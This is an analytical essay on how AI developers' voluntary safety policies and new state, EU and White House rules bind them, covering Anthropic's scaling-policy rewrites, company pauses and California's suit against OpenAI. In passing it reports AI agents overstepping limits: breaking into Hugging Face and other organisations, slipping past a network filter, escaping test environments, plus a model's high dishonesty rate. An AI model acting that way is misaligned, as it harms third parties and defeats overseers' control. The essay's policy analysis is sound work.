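Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises, without conditions, to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model's weights is now a recommendation for the industry.

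Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of its tests and a political climate hostile to regulation. It had considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided this would undermine the policy's intent.

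Anthropic's reasoning fits the formula. The cost of pausing alone for years had risen far above *b* + *K*, so the company could not credibly promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics call this a broken promise. The commenter under Karnofsky's post writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in advance, and urged outsiders to hold it to the thresholds. The commenter had repeatedly warned them that Anthropic could not defend itself against government hackers and would have to abandon that standard, but most of them dismissed the warning. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic in October. Zvi Mowshowitz,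 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei responded by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos. Those decisions show that Anthropic will make sacrifices of its own choosing, but not that it will keep a promise it has come to regret.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month as the rewrite. This is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because Karnofsky had already been arguing for the change for a year. The newsletter makes a stronger, broader point that Anthropic dropped the commitment once it put the company at a disadvantage, even though nobody had to lie and the reasoning was sound.

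Anthropic kept to the letter of its policy but let others believe in a stronger commitment, so whether it broke its word depends on which of its statements count. The policy had always allowed revisions, and a footnote released the company from its commitment under some conditions. But the main text described a commitment, and employees repeated it to people who relied on it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he regrets that people treat every loosening as dishonourable. In its favour, the company made the change openly and before declaring any model over the higher thresholds. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to rivals.

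*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, was published by the research organisation GovAI but gives only their own views. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A report admitting that risks are too high would also cause less alarm than a company stopping work. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise it would not keep.

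They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and in them the company explains why it judged the benefits of continuing to be worth the risks. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, apart from some outside review. They suggest commitments that would place little burden on the company, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's safety goals or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models.

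### Escape clauses tied to rivals

Anthropic broadened the escape clause in its policy before making it the main rule, a change Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

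METR's original 2023 proposal was stricter about such clauses. A company that went ahead because others were doing so would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models, and he doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a similar clause, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether they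 are met.

Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards unless a rival fell short. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, it promises some of them only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals adopt them too.

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay its work until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
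- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall standard, and delay its work if necessary.
- If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay.

The difference matters even if every company means well. Under the old kind of promise, if two developers start with strong safeguards and each promises to keep them until the other weakens theirs, neither has a reason to move and both keep them. Under the new kind, each promises to adopt strong safeguards once the other has them, so each waits for the other to go first and neither acts. The old kind breaks down once there is a third company that never made the promise, which is roughly the situation Anthropic says it faces.

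The conditions also require evidence that a company rarely has about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. Karnofsky calls these commitments a signal of intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem. Outsiders would find it hard to show that a condition had been met and that Anthropic had ignored it.

### Did the company meet its own rule?

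In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported its first lapses, which were minor. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they might have underestimated it. In another area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. It judged the danger minimal in every case. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one produced rushed work. The change may have been a real improvement, but a company's compliance record will always look good if it amends each rule it misses.

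xAI set itself a more exact standard. Its risk management framework of August 2025 made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Soon afterwards, it released a coding model that exceeded the limit. xAI reasoned that people would not widely use a coding model as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. That could be a good argument for a narrower rule, but the published criterion contained no exception for coding models, and xAI made the exception after it knew the score. A limit that allows a model to lie almost half the time was also not a demanding one to miss.

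Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has caused a more important dispute. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the full report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

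Anthropic had revised the threshold on 8 July. Version 3.1 required that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while the July version requires that it "seems likely to lead" to it. Anthropic explained that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing overall, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress arguably is not. But the revision made the threshold harder to reach, a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic might have reached it.

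On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. Readers cannot judge the decision themselves because Anthropic has redacted some of the forecasts that METR saw.

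The determination is the first practical test of the changes made in the February rewrite. Williams and Freund note that the new threshold resembles one in the old policy, which, as Karnofsky reads it, would have required either security against government hackers or a pause. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold triggers security research, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review of risk reports and closer monitoring of internal AI work, but no automatic pause.

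Anthropic declared the threshold met early, on the basis of expectations, which it might not have done if a multi-year pause had followed. This partly supports Karnofsky's argument that people can be more candid about danger when admitting it does not force them to stop. But the filing could also explain Anthropic's frankness. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk, so Anthropic had legal reasons to be frank however its policy was designed.

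### The pauses of summer 2026

Both leading companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in August. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models meant for release. OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August.

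Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, it reported that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and again paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that did not reliably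 stay within its authorised limits in tests.

In every case the company decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again. OpenAI's August pause ended after a fixed period. Its September pause had no end date and depended on the company's own confidence, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the condition for restarting.

These pauses are much better evidence of what companies do after an embarrassing incident than of what a written threshold can make them do. *b* was high because regulators and customers were watching and there was a real chance of another break-in, and each pause lasted only weeks. A company with no safety framework might have done the same. Anthropic's training delay in November is more unusual because, by Amodei's account, no specific incident prompted it.

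Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but wants to slow it down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would notice if he were wrong. A promise to stop if one changes one's mind does not bind anyone, because a sincere person would stop anyway. The old policy was at least an attempt to specify the evidence in advance.

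Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that valued the company at about $1.7 trillion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, the company's prospectus discussed possible policy changes to keep humans in control of developing new models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried that public shareholders would add to the pressure to stay ahead. If so, *c* will rise for Anthropic, and the company will have more to lose from any future promise to slow down.

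### Making a rule harder to drop

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group whose trustees choose some of the directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only once it applies. By July 2026, the company had issued nine versions in less than three years, five of them since February. Some changes tightened the policy, including one that let the trustees request outside reviews.

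A notice period would let staff, customers and legislators object before a weaker rule took effect. It would also reduce what a company gains by dropping a rule. If a model needs three months of extra safeguards and any loosening takes effect only after six, the company gains nothing by changing the rule for that model. The company could also promise that models already in training when it proposes a change will stay under the old rule, which would stop it from moving a threshold just as a model approached it. Notice works less well when a rule requires a long pause, because a company facing a halt of several years would give six months' notice and wait.

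Anthropic's rules would bind it more strongly if loosening them required outside approval. The company could give the trustees a veto over any loosening, instead of a right to be consulted, and remain free to tighten the rules alone. The trustees would need enough technical knowledge and independence to refuse, and people might still doubt a body that Anthropic created. An outside evaluator could hold the same veto, but it would need to know the company's models well and have nothing to lose by refusing.

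The main objection to both measures, from Karnofsky, is that a company that cannot easily change a bad rule may spend years following or evading it. He wants some friction, but less than he met during the year it took to get the rewrite through. One answer is to let the outside body approve urgent changes within days if the company can show that a rule is making its models less safe, not just that it is lowering profits.

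Publishing reasons is the easiest measure, and Anthropic already does much of this. Its explanations would be more useful if it stated in each one what the old rule would have required of current and planned models, so that readers could tell a correction from an exemption. The explanations would also need to be easy to find. Zinner found the November determination in a share prospectus, but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

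A company could also follow Schelling's advice and give someone the right to sue. It might write its release gate into contracts with large customers, so that a breach entitled them to compensation. The gate would then apply until the contracts expired, even if the company changed its policy, but a customer that wanted the newest model quickly would have little reason to enforce it.

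## Laws that AI companies opposed

A company's leaders can loosen its safety framework, but they cannot repeal a law, so AI companies do most of their arguing about oversight laws before the laws pass. In California, AI companies and their trade associations helped defeat one bill in 2024 and narrow its successor. Several companies now support laws similar to those they once opposed, because both their views and the laws have changed.

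### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarises its terms. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It would have had to hire an outside auditor, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules. If a model killed someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

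OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules for the most capable models should come from the federal government and that a state law would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them, including one that stopped the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls having mixed feelings because a fixed list of requirements tends to become outdated. Anthropic had found with its own framework that requirements of little value could take up 95% of its compliance effort while the list missed some of the biggest risks. That problem is much easier to correct in a company's own policy than in a statute.

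Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even when people used them for basic tasks. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted California's authority to regulate AI, which OpenAI had contested.

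### What SB 53 gave up

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the problem. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a narrower bill, SB 53, on it. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed strengthening SB 53, but by September lawmakers had cut the bill back to meet opponents' concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

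| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 as the committee proposed it in July 2025 | SB 53 as law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasons | Allowed; the developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
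| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | Not yet specified; a later draft set $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who can update the definitions | A state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on advice from a state department |

Some of the changes reduced the burden on developers without weakening oversight much. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. Other changes made breaches harder to detect. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so a hired tester who reports a danger has less protection than an employee. They also let companies give the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks of models used only internally, whereas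 the July version would have made the assessments public. A few changes made the law stricter. Lawmakers lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and the final text requires a company to "comply with" its framework as well as implement it.

SB 53's narrower definition of a critical safety incident mattered within a year. The July version of the bill covered loss of control of a model that caused death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property. The final law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers harm on the scale of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI probably had no duty under the law to report the break-in, unless the agents had deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The earlier wording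 might well have covered the break-in. The final law also covers theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, whereas the July version covered the theft itself.

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to register a position on SB 53 in its own name, and it supported the bill. The opposition came from trade associations, through which a company can benefit from lobbying without having to defend it. Anthropic preferred a federal law, but told legislators that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington reached a consensus. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their own safety programmes. Labour unions, child-safety groups and AI safety organisations also supported the bill.

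In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they shared the bill's aims but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. They argued that the law should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small companies could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries from the state. They also thought a $1 million penalty was too high for a possible paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach.

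The worry about theft was reasonable, and the law partly addresses it by allowing redactions and exempting the summaries from public records requests. The argument about small developers is harder to reconcile with the amendments, since lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold fivefold to meet opposition concerns. The grace period would be suitable for a late form, but it would also let a company that released a model without a promised test run the test afterwards, when the harm might already have happened.

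### A duty to keep one's own word

SB 53 requires each large developer to write and follow a safety framework. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for any of them. A developer that violates its framework can face a civil penalty, according to the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that private parties cannot sue over a violation, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

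Suppose a company's framework promises a month of tests by an outside laboratory before any release. If the company releases a model after two weeks of tests, the state can penalise it, even though legislators did not set the one-month standard.

The company can also change the promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Breaking a rule is therefore more expensive under the law than rewriting it, so a sensible company that wants to release early will rewrite it. Public revisions still have some value, because they let customers, staff and legislators see what the company has given up.

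The law also discourages detailed promises, because the state can enforce a commitment to a month of outside tests more easily than a commitment to "appropriate" testing. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic responded to this incentive. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company treats as voluntary. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that registered in support of SB 53, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the law who wanted it to achieve more.

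If Gallagher is right, this is close to creative compliance. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei's worry about rigid lists is an honest reason to keep detailed rules out of a legally binding document, and the voluntary policy may still fall partly under the law, which forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy when it did not, the attorney general could probably act under that provision, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

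A dispute about OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge a breach. In February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity in the framework. As Gallagher points out, nobody outside the company had the job of settling the question before release. A court could settle it afterwards, but judges may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking its own badly worded rule.

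Gallagher also describes a week in February when Google appears to have offered users a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode while citing safety evaluations of an earlier model. Google told The Midas Project that it had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch, but the public could not check this. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define good practice. This is a better argument against legislators writing the tests than for letting a company decide, after a model is ready, which tests it had committed to.

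### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out tougher than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

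Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028, a kind of check that California lawmakers had dropped. Amodei says Anthropic supported SB 315, as well as SB 53 and RAISE, so at least one leading developer was willing to accept outside audits required by law.

Under all three laws, only the legislature can remove the duties, but each company decides much of what its own framework requires. The laws differ more in who judges a breach. In California, the attorney general must learn of a breach from the company's disclosures, an informant or an investigation. New York adds an office whose staff will routinely read the companies' documents. In Illinois, an auditor will have to look for breaches even if nobody has complained. How much that improves on California will depend on the standards the auditors use. Gallagher notes that a company can easily pass an audit against a thin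 framework. Using standards that the company did not write would make the audit a much stronger check.

New York's fines are as weak a deterrent for the largest developers as California's, so a breach would hurt them mainly through bad publicity, lawsuits and the attention of other regulators. All three states' laws constrain a company's rivals better than its own policy can, because the same duties apply to every large developer the laws cover. Enforcing them would be much harder against a foreign company that publishes its weights online and has no assets in the United States. Companies that complain about uneven coverage have a point in such cases, though a state legislature can do little about it.

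### The European Union's code

The European Union's AI Act sets the basic duties itself instead of leaving them to the companies. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

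A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission received it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply to every provider. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information from the Commission.

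OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta may also have been objecting to the European Commission's authority to ask for more than the Act did. Although it did not sign the code, Meta still had to comply with the Act.

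Google signed the code while warning that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Mistral's chief executive joined leaders of more than forty European companies in asking the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years, and about a week later Mistral said it would sign. This looks like acceptance, but signing also gave both companies a more predictable relationship with the body that would enforce the Act, so a company considering only its own interests might have done the same.

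The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $47 billion, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. Four months later, no fine had been widely reported. This is weak evidence that providers were complying, because the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it. Providers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

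### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 partly overlaps with these laws. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page text. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. They also promise that an external auditor will assess the controls and that an independent board committee will receive reports from both the team and the auditor. The law firm notes that the accord mentions turning these steps into law only "over time".

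CNA reports that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how its controls will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance.

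The dates make the promises easier to check. After 31 December, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to explain why. But the companies choose their auditors, set the minimum standards and can miss every date without breaking a law. The accord is also narrow. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the signatories as OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, so the accord doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

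A voluntary promise can gain some legal force if a company misrepresents whether it has kept it. A state could treat a false claim about an auditor as consumer deception, much as California now treats some of OpenAI's safety assurances. The signatories' plan to meet regularly to set standards also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

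### California sues OpenAI

California took the first large legal action over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September or 1 October. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* cautioned that a subpoena was not a finding of any violation. It also reported that Florida's attorney general had asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's work on its most capable models unless a third party oversaw it.

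California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. None of this has been proved in court. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make it give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every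 major laboratory had identified.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The unfair-competition statute lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still be part of the case. But the choice suggests that the older, broader laws were easier to use. The public-nuisance claim does not depend on a framework that the company wrote, and the remedies Bonta wants could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. SB 53 had led to no widely reported penalties in its first eleven months.

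The state also had financial reasons to go easy on the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That dependence may help explain why lawmakers made so many concessions in 2025, but it did not stop the attorney general from suing OpenAI after a serious incident.

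### How opponents came to support regulation

Concessions in drafting explain much of the change from opposing SB 1047 to praising SB 53. They removed most of what companies had disliked about SB 1047, namely the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the larger fines. A company that fought SB 1047 and praises SB 53 may therefore not have changed its opinions since 2024. Concessions do not always win over the opponents who ask for them, though. The trade associations thanked California's lawmakers for improving SB 53 but still opposed it.

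Companies also accept a law more easily when it requires what they already do. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted published frameworks as an industry best practice, and Anthropic told lawmakers that SB 53 would formalise practices it and many others already followed. For such a company, the law adds little work and stops careless rivals from gaining an advantage, so its support is only weak evidence that it would accept a law it disagreed with. Companies can also scale back these practices after the law passes. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

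A company may support a weak law to avoid a stronger one, though it will rarely say so. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a narrower version, which lets a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved as at least equivalent. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork, but its proposal would also have replaced a duty California could enforce with one it could not.

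The White House accord can also help companies avoid legislation, since a government that has just endorsed self-policing has less reason to push for a statute. But a wish to avoid legislation doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both called for binding federal rules before they signed.

### A change of mind after incidents

In June 2026, Amodei argued for binding tests on the basis of new evidence. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so rules written then might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure laws would show when the risks had become definite enough to regulate. He argues that this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities he calls proof that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. He wants independent tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated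 AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed them, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Anthropic's support for the proposal is better evidence of conviction than its support for SB 53, because the proposal would give outsiders the final say over Anthropic's releases. Anthropic kept to this position when officials used a cruder version of that power against Fable and Mythos in the same month. Its objections to that order fit Amodei's demand for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

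Anthropic could have made the same proposal out of self-interest. Once officials had shown that they could withdraw a model by letter, a statute with defined tests would have protected the company better than the existing arrangement did. Anthropic also pays for much of this testing already, so a legal requirement might burden its competitors more. The company promised substantial money to promote its proposal, but this does not establish its motive, since a company would spend money just as readily on a law that merely suited it.

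OpenAI changed its position later, after an accident of its own. In August 2026 it called SB 53 an important foundation and asked California to strengthen it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted better protection against models that get around a company's internal controls. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

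The August proposal would close part of the gap that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed, and would impose a duty that OpenAI had just shown it could fail to meet. OpenAI may plausibly have changed its position because it learned from the accident. But it also had a reputation to repair by then, and new rules would apply to its rivals as well. Its post suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, which could leave the company with one set of rules instead of several. OpenAI's position also changed less than it might seem. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required outside audits, and OpenAI's August request included neither.

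Better evidence would come from what companies do when a provision would hurt them. A company convinced of the need for regulation would support a rule that stopped it from loosening its framework while a model was waiting for release. It would tell its trade association to stop opposing bills that the company praises, or leave the association. It would support state laws until a federal law of similar strength had passed, whereas a company that mainly wanted to escape state laws would support federal rules only if the state laws were abolished first. A convinced company would also keep its position if its circumstances changed, for example if an investigation ended or a rival took the lead.

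Comparing companies would help too. If accidents change companies' views, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations, should have shifted more than developers that have reported no such incidents. If they all shifted together, public anger or the prospect of legislation would be a better explanation. Internal documents could reveal more, and California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's public. The suit also offers a more immediate test of OpenAI's call for stronger rules. OpenAI says it wants developers to watch for serious incidents during training, but Bonta alleges that it refused to give him detailed information about all the incidents it already knew of. A company facing a lawsuit has ordinary legal reasons to say little, but if the court finds that OpenAI withheld records it had a duty to produce, its call for stronger rules will be much harder to believe.

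## Accepting the findings of outside evaluators

Illinois's audits and the auditor promised in the White House accord both rely on outsiders, whose conclusions the company will sometimes think are wrong. The company can say openly that it disagrees with a finding and still accept it by letting the evaluator publish it, taking the steps the rules require in response, and not punishing the evaluator. How hard this is depends on the evaluator's powers.

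### To see, to publish and to stop

An evaluator with the power to inspect a company can test unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. An evaluator with the power to publish can make its conclusions public without the company's permission. An evaluator with the power to stop work can hold up a release or a training run until the company deals with a problem.

Developers have granted access first because it is the smallest concession. An evaluator who has signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) can report a flaw only to the company, so the company gets expert help and keeps every decision. Publication is a larger concession, since a report may reveal trade secrets, worry customers or end up in a lawsuit, and the company cannot take it back. The power to stop a release is the largest, because an outsider then decides when the company may sell a finished model. Access also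 comes first partly as a matter of logic, since an evaluator who has seen nothing has little to publish and no good grounds for stopping a release.

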